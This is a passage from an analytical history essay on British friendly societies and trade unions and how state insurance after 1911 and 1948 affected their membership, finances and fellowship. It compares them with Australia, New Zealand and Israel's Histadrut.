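Downing's attendance counts from five lodges seem to support his view, but most of them come from the Conway lodge in 1914 or later. Even when that lodge sent special summonses, no more than about a quarter of its members ever attended.

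The fifty or so counts from the other four lodges are weaker evidence than they look. Eight of them, from a lodge in Derbyshire, recorded only the officers present. Nearly all the rest are numbers of votes cast in elections, and some were taken after the 1911 National Insurance Act. The counts suggest that attendance was already low around 1900, but they are not enough to establish that it had fallen from an earlier peak or that the Act made no difference.

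The growth of lodges and the decline in meetings are better evidence, because most of both came before the Act introduced state health insurance. The average Oddfellows lodge grew little after about 1900, and a growing share of lodges had been meeting monthly rather than fortnightly since 1845.

The move out of pubs is harder to interpret. In 1879, 79 per cent of a sample of 1,000 English lodges met in pubs. By 1907, 52 per cent of the 798 that could still be traced did so. Victorian reformers wanted lodges to stop drinking, and evenings in a schoolroom may well have been duller. But the most common move was from a pub to a hotel, where members could probably still get a drink. Other lodges moved into Oddfellows' halls, which may have given them a stronger sense of belonging. The move is therefore weak evidence of how much members enjoyed one another's company.

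Large branches seem to have left more of the work to a few people. In three Foresters courts with about 70 to 110 members, roughly half the members had proposed or seconded a recruit. In a court of 517 members in Ipswich, fewer than 4 per cent had. An Oddfellows lodge in Halifax grew from 22 members in 1840 to 118 in 1865, when only 13 per cent held an office. The Benwood lodge, where about half of the 65 full members had served as Noble Grand, was closer to the small British branches.

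At the beginning of the twentieth century, societies in Australia and New Zealand had smaller branches, which met more often and were better attended. They sold much the same insurance, so selling insurance was not enough by itself to keep members away from meetings. Downing thinks these societies were livelier mainly because the movement there was younger and because newcomers used lodges to make friends in places where they knew nobody.

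### Could a hollow lodge still be a good insurer?

The Manchester Unity of about 1900 suggests that a friendly society could survive low attendance at meetings, at least for a while. The order had hundreds of thousands of members and was technically solvent, although most members probably seldom went to a meeting. A small group of committed officers kept the lodges going. At a lodge in Bury between 1906 and 1908, nearly two-thirds of the officers attended at least four-fifths of the fortnightly meetings. Better bookkeeping and regular valuations also made a lodge's finances less dependent on what members knew about one another.

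But the insurance still depended partly on fellowship, as the higher claims in large New Zealand branches suggest. Financial reform also required some members to accept a worse deal for the sake of the society, and Downing credits the reform's success to their loyalty. The Oddfellows took the hardest steps between 1853 and 1874, when their lodges were smaller and met more often. We do not know whether the members of 1900 would have made the same sacrifice.

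A member who never came to meetings also had less reason to stay if someone else offered him the same insurance. So the internal-decline view and Beito's can both be true. A lodge might have lost its fellowship for reasons unrelated to the state, and that loss might have made it easier for the state to replace.

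## The view that public provision improved on a patchy and exclusive system

Defenders of public provision argue that the societies protected too few people and gave them too little, so most people gained when the state took over. This argument does not depend on why the societies declined. It was the usual view for a generation after 1945. Harris and Bridgen (2007), in *The 'mixed economy of welfare' and the historiography of welfare provision*, recall that historians often assumed that the growth of state welfare was both desirable and inevitable. Its inevitability is doubtful, since the British societies were still growing when the state stepped in. Whether it was desirable depends first on whom the societies had left out.

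### Who stayed outside

The historian Bentley Gilbert wrote in 1966 that friendly society membership was "the badge of the skilled worker" and had no appeal for the "grey, faceless, lower third of the working class". Treble (1970) quotes him with approval in *The Attitudes of Friendly Societies towards the Movement in Great Britain*. Local studies have since weakened the claim, as Weinbren shows in *'Imagined Families'*. In the East Riding of Yorkshire between 1830 and 1914, the big friendly society orders enrolled just under half of all adult men and were the main form of organisation among labourers.

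Steady pay probably mattered more than skill. A labourer could afford even the Manchester Unity while his wages came in, but a man with three days' work a week would have struggled to keep up his dues. The Historical Association's *The world in 1913* estimates that about 80 per cent of male workers belonged to a society at some point. But that figure includes men who later left and so had no sick pay when they were older.

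Few women belonged to friendly societies. A royal commission reported in 1874 that England and Wales had 460 registered women's societies with 27,107 members. Its secretary had recently estimated total membership of all societies at about four million. The commission's count missed many women's societies. Another 177 sent no return, and in Nottinghamshire in 1886 only 31 of at least 120 had registered. Even if the true membership was five times as high, women's societies held under 4 per cent of all members. Until 1882 a husband also had a legal right to his wife's benefits.

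Clubs also turned away bad risks. Southall's *Neither State nor Market* reports that London ironfounders set up their own society in 1826 partly because other sick clubs refused them because of their unhealthy trade. His figures for an early engineering union show why clubs were selective, with men over sixty eight times as likely as men under thirty to be sick for more than half the year.

A voluntary club could hardly admit everybody, because its healthy young members were free to join a stricter club nearby. A state can do so because it can require healthy people to stay in its scheme.

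The Benwood lodge admitted only white men, though it had no actuarial reason to exclude others by race. According to the Social Welfare History Project's *Reciprocal Aid*, the Boston abolitionist Prince Hall founded African Lodge No. 459 after a white lodge turned him away. Black Americans later built many orders of their own. Skocpol and Oser, in *Organization Despite Adversity* (2004), find that in regions where Black Americans lived in significant numbers, they often had more lodges per head than whites, and that women played a much larger part in Black orders than in white ones.

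White orders tried to destroy these rivals. In 1904 the leaders of three white orders began a campaign of legislation and lawsuits that spread to at least 29 states, as Liazos and Ganz recount in *African American Fraternal Orders and the Legal Defense of the Right to Organize* (2016). The black orders won in the Supreme Court in 1912 and again in 1929. The Chicago survey of 1919 suggests that most black families had at least some life insurance despite their exclusion from white orders. But exclusion confined them to sharing risks with people who were mostly poor as well, and it led to twenty-five years of legal trouble.

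### Coverage before and after compulsion

Britain's later Royal Commission on National Health Insurance reported an estimate that friendly societies and unions had enrolled about a third of the people the 1911 Act was to cover. Green's figures, nine million people enrolled and twelve million to be covered, imply three-quarters.

Much of the gap arises because Green's total includes societies that paid no sick benefit. The registered societies that did pay it had 4.7 million members, or 39 per cent of twelve million, but this counts some men twice because they belonged to two societies. Adding everyone in the unregistered clubs brings the share to 59 per cent, though it is unclear how many of those clubs paid sick benefit. Probably between a third and three-fifths of the twelve million were covered for sick pay, and the rest gained cover when insurance became compulsory.

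Public schemes also had gaps. The 1911 Act insured people through their jobs, so a woman who kept house had no claim to state sick pay, just as she had none to sick pay from her husband's lodge. State unemployment insurance at first covered only a few trades. *Who were the unemployed* (Whiteside, 2015) reports that after the First World War it covered nearly all manual workers, but not farm workers or domestic servants. The United States left the same two groups out of old-age insurance in 1935, and many black Americans worked in those jobs.

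The economic historian Paul Johnson distinguishes contractual welfare, which people earn by paying in, from solidaristic welfare, which they can get without having paid. Harris, in *Solidarity and the Welfare State*, classes Britain's contributory pensions of 1925 as contractual. The 1911 Act was also contractual, and in that respect resembled a large friendly society. The tax-funded pension of 1908 did more for people who had never been able to keep up their dues.

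### What a claim was worth

Members of the best funds did well by the standards of the day. In the 1860s the Amalgamated Society of Engineers (ASE), a union of skilled metalworkers, paid sick members 10 shillings a week for the first twenty-six weeks and 5 shillings a week for the rest of the illness. Unemployed members drew 10 shillings a week for fourteen weeks, then a lower rate with no time limit. Worn-out members over fifty could draw a pension of 7 to 9 shillings a week after eighteen years of membership. Skilled engineers earned 30 to 40 shillings a week, so full sick pay replaced between a quarter and a third of their wages.

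The first state benefits were smaller than those of a strong union. The 1908 pension was at most 5 shillings a week, and the 1911 Act paid an unemployed man 7 shillings a week for up to fifteen weeks in a year. An engineer in a strong union therefore gained little from the state benefits, as long as his union could pay.

The Amalgamated Society of Engineers charged a shilling a week, which was about 3 per cent of an engineer's wage and a tenth of a labourer's. Earlier trade clubs had often charged a shilling a month, and they collapsed in slumps. The dues needed to keep a fund going through a slump were therefore too high for the workers who most needed one.

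Sick clubs were cheaper, but many of the small independent ones did not last. Gorsky found that in the societies of nineteenth-century Bristol, trust and close personal ties could not avert the actuarial risks. A small club might have to close if the young men of its village joined a different one. A government might cut a benefit, but it would not have to close for that reason.

### Risks that strike everyone at once

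Friendly societies rarely offered unemployment insurance. In 1895 the Board of Trade knew of only one non-union society that did, the Loughton Mutual Labour Aid Society in Essex, which had fewer than forty members.

Mutual insurance works well for sickness because, epidemics aside, people fall ill at different times. If each member has a 3 per cent chance of being ill in any week, a lodge of 100 averages three claims a week, and ordinary bad luck will sometimes double that. A fund of 10,000 averages 300 claims, and the same degree of bad luck adds only about a tenth. Small lodges are therefore fragile, and merging them helps.

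Now suppose that the fund insures against unemployment, that 3 per cent of members are normally out of work, and that a slump raises this to 20 per cent. The lodge has 20 claims and the big fund has 2,000, so the big fund is no better protected. Fewer members are also left to pay, so if each claimant gets 10 shillings a week, the cost to each working member rises from under 4d to 2s 6d, just when employers are cutting wages.

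The general rule is a short formula. If each member's claims have variance σ², and the claims of any two members have correlation ρ, then the variance of the average claim in a fund of *n* members is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

The second term shrinks as the fund grows, but the first does not. If ρ is zero, a large enough fund is almost perfectly steady. If ρ is 0.1, the variance never falls below a tenth of a single member's, however many people join. Ageing is a slow risk of the same kind, because the friends in a lodge grow old at the same time.

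When a slump puts many members out of work at once, a fund has to draw on people the slump has missed or on money saved in better years. British unions at first relied on places the slump had missed, paying unemployed members to tramp from town to town in search of work. In 1848, possibly the first slump to hit the whole country severely at once left them with nowhere better to go. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers (ASE) later relied on large dues and reserves.

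Before the state did so, only unions could insure workers against unemployment. They were best able to check claims because they knew which workshops were hiring, and they could expel a man who cheated. But their members worked in the same trade and tended to lose their jobs together, which left unions badly placed to pay. A state can spread the cost across trades, tax those still in work and borrow until business recovers.

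Crouch (1999) writes that British unions' schemes "took a severe beating" from the unemployment of the late 1920s, and that the unions gradually decided to leave the work to others. State insurance was already running by then, so this is imperfect evidence of how the unions would have managed alone. Southall, who admires the union schemes, concedes that mass unemployment might have destroyed them anyway.

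### The argument from freedom

Depending on people one knows brings obligations besides paying dues. The ASE required a member on sick pay to be home by eight in the evening in summer and six in winter. At Benwood, a man who refused to sit up all night with a sick member he disliked could expect a fine.

Women's societies often judged their members' sexual conduct. About a tenth of those that sent their rule books to the government in 1793 paid childbirth benefit only to married mothers, and one Nottinghamshire society expelled any member who bore an illegitimate child. A more lenient society in Ashford, Derbyshire, paid for a first illegitimate child but not for illegitimate twins.

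The threat of expulsion was worst for old men. An ASE member could lose his pension if he refused to strike, or if he accepted lower wages without a good reason. He would lose all future benefits, however long he had paid in, and would be too old to join again.

The argument from freedom is that a legal right to a benefit frees people from having to please those who would otherwise support them. A pensioner who quarrels with his neighbours or leaves his union still gets his money. A widow with a pension has less need to please the son she lives with, whether or not he helps her less as a result.

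Admirers of the lodges can reply that members chose their club and could vote on its rules. Beito counts the moral code as a benefit, because initiates adopted what he calls "survival values". The state also inspected people when it means-tested the 1908 pension. Southall thinks officials are worse than fellow members at judging doubtful claims, because officials will never need to claim from the same fund.

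Union benefits could also make a man freer at work. If his employer cut his pay below the union's standard rate, he could leave and draw unemployment pay from the union. Officials of the state scheme judged such cases by his previous wage rather than the union rate, which caused constant friction with the unions.

The argument from freedom is therefore most persuasive for people who could not easily go elsewhere, such as an unmarried mother or an old member with decades of dues at stake. It is weaker for a young craftsman with a vote in his branch and other clubs to choose from.

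### What the leaders conceded

Many society leaders disliked state welfare on principle. Claverhouse Graham, a former head of the Manchester Unity, said in 1899 that providing for the thrifty and the thriftless on the same terms would be "a most immoral transaction". But leaders found it harder to say what should happen to people outside the societies. In 1898 the Foresters' delegates resolved by 305 votes to 17 that their order already had a pension scheme, and that pensions for non-members were a matter for those responsible for "the community at large". Treble suspects that the delegates mainly wanted the subject off the agenda, but in passing the resolution they still conceded that the order had nothing to offer outsiders.

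The Oddfellows were more evenly split. Their delegates passed a motion on pensions by 290 votes to 244 in 1896, and defeated one by 301 to 241 two years later.

Harris finds a similar ambivalence about health insurance among leaders who distrusted state welfare but could not deny the limits of what they themselves offered. In 1910 the Foresters' magazine published an article called "A proposed tax on thrift" and two others that answered "Yes" to the question of whether state insurance was desirable. History Workshop's *Risk and Uncertainty* describes a wider shift within the lodges, from the belief that a working man should provide for himself and his dependants towards a belief in collective responsibility.

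Harris also argues that state welfare was less a cause of the societies' difficulties than a response to them. He blames those difficulties on changes in working-class culture and competition from commercial insurers. In *Covid-19, mutual aid and the impact of history*, he makes the milder claim that the reforms were as much a response as a cause. His argument fits the societies' limited reach better than their finances, since by about 1900 the largest order could pay the benefits it had promised.

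### Could subsidies have filled the gaps?

Those who think the state destroyed mutual aid can answer that coverage was growing and that the government could have paid dues for people too poor to join.

Unemployment cover through trade unions was growing fast. The number of members entitled to unemployment pay almost quadrupled between 1892 and 1908, to 1.46 million, though part of the rise came from a change in how officials counted. Union membership then grew from 2.5 million to 4.1 million by 1913. Southall calculates that if the share of members with cover stayed the same, union schemes would have protected 2.44 million workers at the end of 1913. The state scheme covered 2.33 million in July 1914, mostly in the trades where union insurance was oldest. He concludes that the Act did less to extend insurance than to remove the need to join a union to get it. But unskilled workers were the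 least likely to have cover, so his figure is too high if they made up much of the growth in membership.

Sick pay was spreading more slowly. Friendly society membership grew by about 2.5 per cent a year before 1910. At that rate, the number of people in registered societies that paid sick benefit would have taken until about 1948 to grow from 4.7 million to twelve million, even if the workforce had not grown. The last people to join would also have been the hardest to insure.

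There is some evidence that subsidies could have worked. Whiteside describes municipal experiments in extending union unemployment cover before national schemes existed, and several countries later adopted the Ghent system, in which the state subsidises funds tied to unions. Britain had a modest indirect subsidy from 1904, when Poor Law officials had to start ignoring the first 5 shillings a week of an applicant's friendly society income, so that a man who had insured himself did not lose relief because of it. The societies had lobbied for this rule, but they were warier of direct payments. In an 1893 report, the Foresters were "strongly averse" to subsidies for pensions from either national or local taxes.

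Subsidies alone would not have opened the lodges to everyone, because members could still have rejected applicants for their health, character or race. To prevent this, a government would have had to attach conditions to the money and so take some control over admissions. In 1911 Parliament instead made insurance compulsory, added public money and let the societies run the scheme for their own members.

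## British friendly societies under National Insurance, 1911 to 1948 and after

Charles Loch, secretary of the Charity Organisation Society and an honorary Oddfellow, called the 1911 National Insurance Act "the death warrant of the friendly societies". The Historical Association's article on the societies quotes him and describes this as a pardonable exaggeration. From January 1913 most British wage earners had sick pay and a doctor even if they had never belonged to a lodge. If people had joined lodges only for those benefits, as the strongest version of Beito's and Green's argument implies, the lodges should soon have started losing members.

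### How the scheme worked

Insurance was compulsory for manual workers and for other employees over sixteen who earned less than £160 a year. According to Downing, the employer bought a sevenpenny stamp at the post office each week, stuck it on the worker's card and took fourpence of the cost out of the worker's wages. The worker gave the card to an approved society of his choice, which paid him when he fell ill. The government met twopence of every ninepence that the society paid out.

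A sick man received 10 shillings a week for up to twenty-six weeks, and a woman received 7s 6d. After that the benefit fell to 5 shillings. Insured people also received free treatment from a general practitioner, sanatorium care if they caught tuberculosis, and a maternity payment. The scheme did not cover the first three days of an illness or funeral costs.

An approved society could not make a profit and had to be under its members' control. The first draft of the bill also required 10,000 members, but according to the Royal Commission on National Health Insurance the government dropped this minimum before the bill passed, so even a very small club could apply. Societies could refuse an applicant for any reason except age. If a valuation showed a surplus, the members could choose which extra benefits to spend it on. David Lloyd George, the minister behind the Act, thought people would watch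 one another's claims only if they had a stake in the fund.

The societies needed the government's approval, but the government needed them just as much because they already had local secretaries, sick visitors and records. The Royal Commission thought a scheme that failed to build on them would have had little chance of surviving.

But the societies had to share the work with door-to-door insurance companies, the largest of which was the Prudential. These companies set up separate non-profit approved societies. Officials interpreted the rule about members' control loosely, and a man who insured through the Prudential had no lodge to attend or lodge officers to elect. Company agents now had an official reason to call at people's homes, and could sell private policies on the same visit. History Hit's *Bands of Brothers* adds that many women disliked meetings in pubs and preferred a visit from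 "the man from the Pru".

### The Foresters before and after the Act

Downing tested the effect of the scheme on 200 randomly chosen English courts of the Ancient Order of Foresters, using the order's annual directories from 1909 to 1922, excluding the war years. Some courts never took on any state members, so he could compare courts inside the scheme both with courts outside it and with their own past. He focused on the courts' voluntary members, who bought the Foresters' own insurance, often in addition to the state's.

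| Average for the sampled courts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New voluntary members a year, per 100 existing | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Days of sickness a year, per member | 17.5 | 17.0 |
| Funds per member | £10.99 | £13.22 |

Recruitment to the voluntary side rose by more than half, the reverse of what Loch expected. Some of the rise may have been a recovery from the war, since recruitment also picked up after 1918 in New Zealand, which had no such scheme. But recruitment also surged in 1912, before the war, when workers had to choose an approved society. The Foresters' voluntary membership rose from 531,107 in 1911 to 610,772 in December 1912.

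State insurance helped friendly societies sell voluntary insurance because it brought people to their local branches and left gaps in their cover. A leaflet from about 1920 offered state-insured members extra sick pay for between a penny and threepence a week, starting on the first day of illness and continuing after the twenty-sixth week. For fourpence a week, a twenty-year-old could also buy a funeral benefit of £48.

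The state scheme improved the courts' finances. Everyone in it paid the same contribution, so members who were already old when it began would cost far more than they paid in. The government therefore credited each approved society with a reserve for its older members, and set contributions high enough for younger people to pay off the resulting debt over time. Courts that had saved for decades to cover older members' sick pay could now use part of that money for other purposes. This released about £10 million across the friendly societies.

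Downing estimates that taking part in the scheme added about £231 to a court's funds (95 per cent confidence interval £103 to £359). The average court had about £2,087. The Foresters as a whole moved from a shortfall of £1.73 per member in 1907 to a surplus of £2.01 in the mid-1920s. In 1921 and 1925 the Foresters and the Oddfellows could afford to restore the original terms of members who had accepted higher dues or lower benefits during the earlier financial reforms.

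Downing's other estimates have wide margins of error. He found no significant effect on sickness claims, but one of his estimates is compatible with anything from about three fewer days a year per member to five more, which would be a rise of over a quarter. He also found no significant effect on closures and mergers, but his estimate allows for an increase of up to about one and a half percentage points in a court's annual chance of disappearing. Downing considers this marginal, but an extra risk of that size every year would remove roughly one court in seven over a decade. The study is good evidence that the Act did not quickly destroy the Foresters, but it could easily have missed a slow loss of branches.

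The rise in membership did not last. By 1925 the Foresters had fewer voluntary members than in 1911, and the number who paid into both the state and the voluntary sides had been falling since 1913. Downing calls the period an "Indian summer", a temporary success late in the movement's life. The order's membership had already been falling since 1902, so the Act seems to have only interrupted the decline.

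### The societies that grew fastest

Other kinds of society fared very differently. V. A. Burrows, writing for actuaries in *On Friendly Societies Since the Advent of National Health Insurance* (1932), thought the years since 1911 had changed even "the outlook of the members". Downing reproduces Burrows's membership figures.

| Type of society | Members in 1910 | Members in 1928 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
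| Orders with branches | 2,782,953 | 3,048,087 | +9.5% |
| Local societies | 1,277,185 | 1,145,389 | −10% |
| Deposit societies | 381,491 | 1,377,954 | +261% |
| Death and burial societies | 855,962 | 231,861 | −73% |

Deposit societies combined insurance with a personal savings account. By 1928 they had an average of 14,000 members each, far too many to know one another. The average local society had also grown, from about 410 members to more than a thousand. Many people evidently still wanted non-profit insurance after the state began providing insurance, but they increasingly bought it from organisations that required only payment from them.

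The Act contributed to this by giving every approved society access to the same new customers. A firm with paid agents was better placed to recruit them than a lodge whose secretary did the job in the evenings. But the trend was already well established. Between 1900 and 1912 the number of policies with door-to-door insurance companies rose by 107 per cent, while the Foresters shrank by 3 per cent.

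Membership figures from just before the Second World War are also evidence against a collapse. Harris records that in September 1938 the societies at the National Conference of Friendly Societies had 7.3 million voluntary members and 5.9 million state members. The conference had represented 5.8 million members in 1910, but the number of societies taking part had since risen from 47 to 92, so we cannot tell from these totals whether the movement grew. Still, millions of people were paying for voluntary membership after a quarter of a century of compulsory insurance.

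### Australia and New Zealand

Australia and New Zealand had the same orders as Britain but no national health insurance before the Second World War. Their societies grew quickly from 1900 to 1914, stopped growing during the war, and grew again after it. Membership of the British orders spiked in 1912 and then stagnated again.

Downing concludes from the timing of membership changes that national insurance helped the societies. British membership was nearly flat before the Act, jumped when it came in, and was nearly flat again afterwards, while Australia and New Zealand had no such jump. In his English sample, the number of members leaving each year also fell, from 3.7 per hundred before the scheme to 1.5 after it began, while in New Zealand districts it hardly changed, from 5.6 to 5.3. He suspects that English members stayed because many were now paying only a few pence for a small top-up.

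The comparison is a much weaker guide to the long run, because the countries differed in other important ways. The movement was younger in Australia and New Zealand. The average member of a New Zealand branch was about 35 in the years before the war, compared with 42 in the English courts. The Australian and New Zealand societies also faced far less commercial competition. In 1906 Australia had about seven door-to-door life insurance policies for every hundred people, and Britain had 98. Either difference could explain why they kept growing, and we cannot tell how the British orders would have fared in the 1920s without the Act.

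New Zealand also tried a smaller form of state provision, the National Provident Fund, which from 1911 offered subsidised pensions to anyone who chose to contribute. The head of the Oddfellows in Wellington called the government "an out-and-out competitor". But at the end of 1913 fewer than 2 per cent of men of eligible age were contributing, so the societies' survival is weak evidence of how they would have coped with a serious rival.

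### What members no longer decided

Members can lose control of a society even if it keeps its membership and its money. The best evidence for critics of the Act concerns this loss of control, beginning with control over the doctors.

Before 1911 a lodge could replace a doctor who signed any certificate he was asked for. Under the Act doctors joined a local panel and received a yearly fee for each insured patient on their lists. The lodge still paid the sick benefit, but it no longer employed the doctor who authorised it and had lost most of its power over him. Individual patients could still put pressure on doctors, since those who refused certificates got a reputation for it and lost patients, according to Gilbert, whom Downing cites. When a society disputed a claim, the insurance commissioners tended to side with the doctor and to dismiss neighbours' reports, which lodges had always relied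 on, as hearsay.

On the state side, the proportion of insured men who claimed in a year rose from 14 per cent in 1921 to 23 per cent in 1927. The actuary Alfred Watson noticed that many people recovered just after twenty-six weeks, when their benefit was halved. Downing found no comparable effect on the Foresters' voluntary side, but his sample ends in 1922, before most of the rise in state claims. The Foresters' own sickness figures also climbed steeply from 1921. Downing attributes this to an older and smaller membership, which is plausible but untested.

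The Act let members decide how to spend a surplus, but they had less say over money than this implied. Whitehall held the funds, and Whiteside has shown that the government actuary's cautious valuations left many societies with little to distribute. The government's share of the scheme's income also fell, from 25 per cent in 1915 to 16 per cent in 1932.

National Insurance paperwork changed who could run a lodge. A branch secretary had to keep nine account books and sort insured people into twenty-one categories. One lodge secretary in Norfolk built a shed in his garden in the early 1930s to hold the records. The work usually got done, since in 1923 only 2 per cent of friendly society branches in the scheme had any fault in their accounts. But Burrows reported that many secretaries who had managed under the old system resigned, and that many lodges felt they had to pay for clerical help.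 The Benwood practice of rotating offices among ordinary members would have been difficult to combine with this much bookkeeping.

The Foresters merged some of their local branches, known as courts, into 133 new ones so that they could qualify for the scheme, and in 1915 the Oddfellows asked lodges with fewer than a hundred members to join their neighbours. However, the average Foresters court had grown most between 1882 and 1902, well before the Act.

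It is similarly hard to blame the Act for empty meetings, since Wilkinson was already complaining about absent members in 1888. In the 1940s an old member did tell the research organisation Mass Observation, "The government's cut out all the friendliness", and said that his society no longer met. But older habits seem to have survived for a time. When a government committee questioned branches shortly after the new scheme began, over 95 per cent said that they visited sick members every week. These were officials reporting on their own diligence, but the minute books of an Oddfellows lodge in Chester also show that it was still checking claims long after the Act.

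The scheme therefore probably weakened members' ability to act together more than it reduced their numbers. They could still elect officers, but the officers no longer controlled the doctor or much of the money. Attendance at meetings had been low for decades, so the loss of these powers may have bothered few members at the time.

### Regulation and co-option

Schneider (2026), in *Unfriendly to Friendly Societies*, argues that the societies had been giving up their independence since the eighteenth century, and sees the welfare state as the final stage of their co-option. The article appeared in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, whose readers tend to be hostile to state welfare.

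A 1793 Act offered friendly societies legal recognition. A registered society could sue for stolen funds, invest in government debt and avoid some taxes, in return for following rules about how it managed its money. Some societies had themselves petitioned for recognition, and the Act's sponsor consulted members while drafting it. Later laws added a central registrar and required societies to provide more financial information.

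The state also wanted political reassurance. After a court transported some Dorset labourers to Australia under a law against secret oaths, the Oddfellows replaced their oath with a promise. In 1837 they banned political songs and toasts, and in 1841 they limited benefits to members who were "well attached to the Queen and Government".

Schneider thinks each of these bargains looked sensible by itself, because the societies gained security and the state gained oversight. Nobody judged the process as a whole. By 1911 the societies were used to official supervision, and he argues that the Act then turned them into branches of the state. He adds that the state also lost, because workers who no longer found an identity in their lodges turned to trade unions and class politics.

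The societies multiplied under regulation, so the early part of this account does not establish that regulation weakened them. Schneider himself reports that Bristol had records of only nine societies before 1793 and of forty-one more founded between 1793 and 1815. Financial supervision also helped the big orders become solvent.

Schneider's description of what happened after 1911 is too sweeping. He writes that the societies stopped organising events, dropped their rituals and abandoned rules about conduct. But Harris cites newsreel footage of the Foresters' first "pilgrimage", held in the 1920s in memory of Little John, Robin Hood's companion. Schneider also says that the Oddfellows kept their rituals, which is hard to reconcile with his general claim. And most of the Foresters' voluntary business remained their own, with separate accounts and funds.

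Schneider is more convincing about the danger of incremental bargains. An organisation that takes on public work may reshape its offices, records and recruitment around it, and then has no good response when the government decides to do the work itself.

### The break of 1948

In 1911 the government could not easily have insured twelve million people without the societies. By the 1940s it had run a national scheme for thirty years and needed them much less. It also had reason to be dissatisfied with the arrangement, because everyone paid the same contribution but the extra benefits depended on how well each person's society had done. An official inquiry in the mid-1920s had said that a man who picked a poor society was partly responsible for his own misfortune, a principle that is hard to justify in a compulsory scheme.

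William Beveridge condemned the approved societies in his 1942 report, but he wanted friendly societies that paid their own sick benefits to continue paying state sick benefits as the government's agents. The post-war Labour government decided to pay benefits through its own offices instead, and the societies lost their official role in July 1948.

Beveridge published *Voluntary Action* in the same year. He had come to think that the 1911 scheme helped the societies as insurers but harmed them as social bodies, and several later historians have agreed. He still wanted the state to leave room for voluntary associations and to encourage them. He is hard to place on either side of the dispute over the welfare state, since he had designed much of the new system and regretted the loss of part of what it replaced.

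The British case suggests a general distinction between providing a service through mutual societies and bypassing them. In 1911 the state provided insurance through the societies, which brought them members and money. When it bypassed them in 1948, people no longer had any official reason to deal with a lodge, so secretaries could not sell top-up insurance to people bringing in their cards.

But the government also provided more when it bypassed the societies in 1948. The 1911 scheme had left out funerals and the first days of illness, and the Foresters benefited from both gaps. History Hit lists grants for funeral costs, along with the National Health Service and the changes to National Insurance, among the reforms that left the societies "out in the cold". Even as the state's agents, the societies might have struggled after 1948 because they had less to add. We therefore cannot use the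 British case to separate the effect of bypassing the societies from the effect of providing more.

### After 1948

The evidence for what happened next is much weaker than Downing's evidence for 1911. *Friendly Societies* (1953), an actuarial paper, called the movement's rapid decline undeniable and reported that the number of registered societies and branches, excluding collecting societies, fell from 19,429 in 1939 to 15,226 in 1950.

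This is a fall of more than a fifth, but it is weak evidence about the effect of 1948. Nearly nine of the eleven years came before July 1948, and six of them were years of war. Of the 4,203 bodies that disappeared, 2,590 were branches of the big orders, which were centralising and merging. Many of those branches carried on as agencies after they came off the register, and some of the other societies had merged as well. A count of organisations also does not directly measure membership. A proper test would need yearly figures for members and new recruits before and after July 1948, preferably for societies that had relied on state business to different degrees.

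New Zealand offers a little more evidence. Its Social Security Act of 1938 led to state payment for medical care that lodges had previously arranged through their own doctors. *Lodge Benefits*, an Auckland newspaper report, describes how the Manchester Unity's local district tried to adapt by advising its lodges to seek new contracts under which doctors would accept the state's payment in full settlement for any service the state covered. New Zealand's lodges had 83,022 members at the end of 1945 and 76,021 four years later. The yearly loss slowed from about 3 per cent in 1946 to less than 1.5 per cent in 1949, so the decline was gradual. It fits the idea that state provision bypassing the societies weakened them, but the figures begin several years after the change and don't show the trend before it.

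Some mutual bodies survived by finding different work. Before the National Health Service, hospital contributory schemes collected small regular payments from workers towards the cost of hospital treatment. They lost that purpose in 1948, when hospital treatment became free. Gorsky traces today's health cash plans, which pay members modest sums towards health costs, back to the same movement. Such cases count against any claim that a mutual organisation must disappear once the state takes over its main function. Nisbet could reply that the new plans kept the insurance but not the community, since members may never meet.

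The first half of the distinction therefore has reasonably good support. Working through the societies brought the Foresters recruits and money for at least a decade, though it gave their commercial rivals the same opportunity. The second half, that bypassing the societies made them decline, is plausible and fits the direction of the later figures. But the size of the fall after 1948 is not a reliable measure of the state's effect, because rising wages, new entertainments and commercial insurance could all have reduced membership in the same years.

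The societies were still important enough in the 1990s to need new legislation. In March 1992 Lord Brabazon of Tara told the House of Lords that the government had consulted the societies extensively on a bill to replace part of their old legal framework (Hansard, 1992). The Foresters still exist as a mutual that sells savings plans and life insurance. The Oddfellows also have branches, and now emphasise social events and support for members more than sick pay. Their own history, *Take our historical tour*, describes with pride the order's part in National Insurance, and says that the order's actuarial tables were the model for the government's.

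## Trade unions that lost their role in insurance: Israel and Finland

Trade unions in Israel and Finland offer a cleaner test than Britain's friendly societies, which lost their official role just as the state widened its own benefits. In both countries, many people had joined a union mainly to get insurance, and during the 1990s it became possible to get much the same insurance without joining.

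### The Histadrut and its health fund

Jewish settlers in Palestine founded the Histadrut, a general federation of labour, in 1920, almost three decades before Israel became a state. According to Shalev's *The Labor Movement in Israel* (1996), it bargained over wages but also owned, alone or with partners, the country's largest bank and biggest industrial group, and ran pension funds and a health fund that served most Israeli households. People joined the federation itself rather than a union at their workplace, and political parties nominated its officers. It claimed to speak for about two-thirds of Israeli adults and to negotiate for 85 per cent of wage earners.

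Many of the Histadrut's members had little use for a union. Surveys of Jewish adults suggested that at least half of the self-employed belonged, and Shalev thinks the health fund attracted them. Israel had no state health system, and the Histadrut's insurance was the cheapest available. *Israeli unions under attack from Labour* (Helm, 1993) reported that most members had joined solely for the insurance, and that it took up to three-quarters of their dues. The rest paid for the unions and a large bureaucracy, so self-employed members who only wanted health care were also helping to pay for other people's wage bargaining.

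Unlike the men of the Benwood lodge, Histadrut members depended on one another mainly through dues, with the healthy paying for the treatment of the sick.

Haim Ramon, the health minister in a Labor government, proposed a national insurance scheme in 1993. The Histadrut's leaders warned that it would "kill" the organisation. The following year Ramon led a rebel faction that ousted them, and he took over the federation.

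Israel's National Health Insurance Law took effect in 1995. A compulsory health tax replaced the voluntary dues people had paid to health funds, according to the Taub Center, an Israeli research institute. After that, anyone could use the Histadrut's fund without joining the Histadrut.

### How many members left

JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that the law immediately cut the Histadrut's membership from 1.8 million to 200,000, though the federation had since regained some members. These figures are a poor measure of the change among employees, because the 1.8 million must have included many self-employed people and others with no employer to bargain with.

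Union density, the share of employees who belong to a union, is a better measure. Mundlak (2016), in *Organizing Workers in "Hybrid Systems"*, puts it at 65 per cent in 1990 and 24 per cent in 2013. The Bank of Israel's *Employee unionization in Israel 2014 2018* gives 45 per cent for 2000 and 23 per cent for 2012, and Cohen, in *Proportion of Israeli Workers in Unions Rises to 25%*, gives 34 per cent for 2006. Density could not have been near 45 per cent in 2000 if nine out of ten employees in the Histadrut had left for good in 1995.

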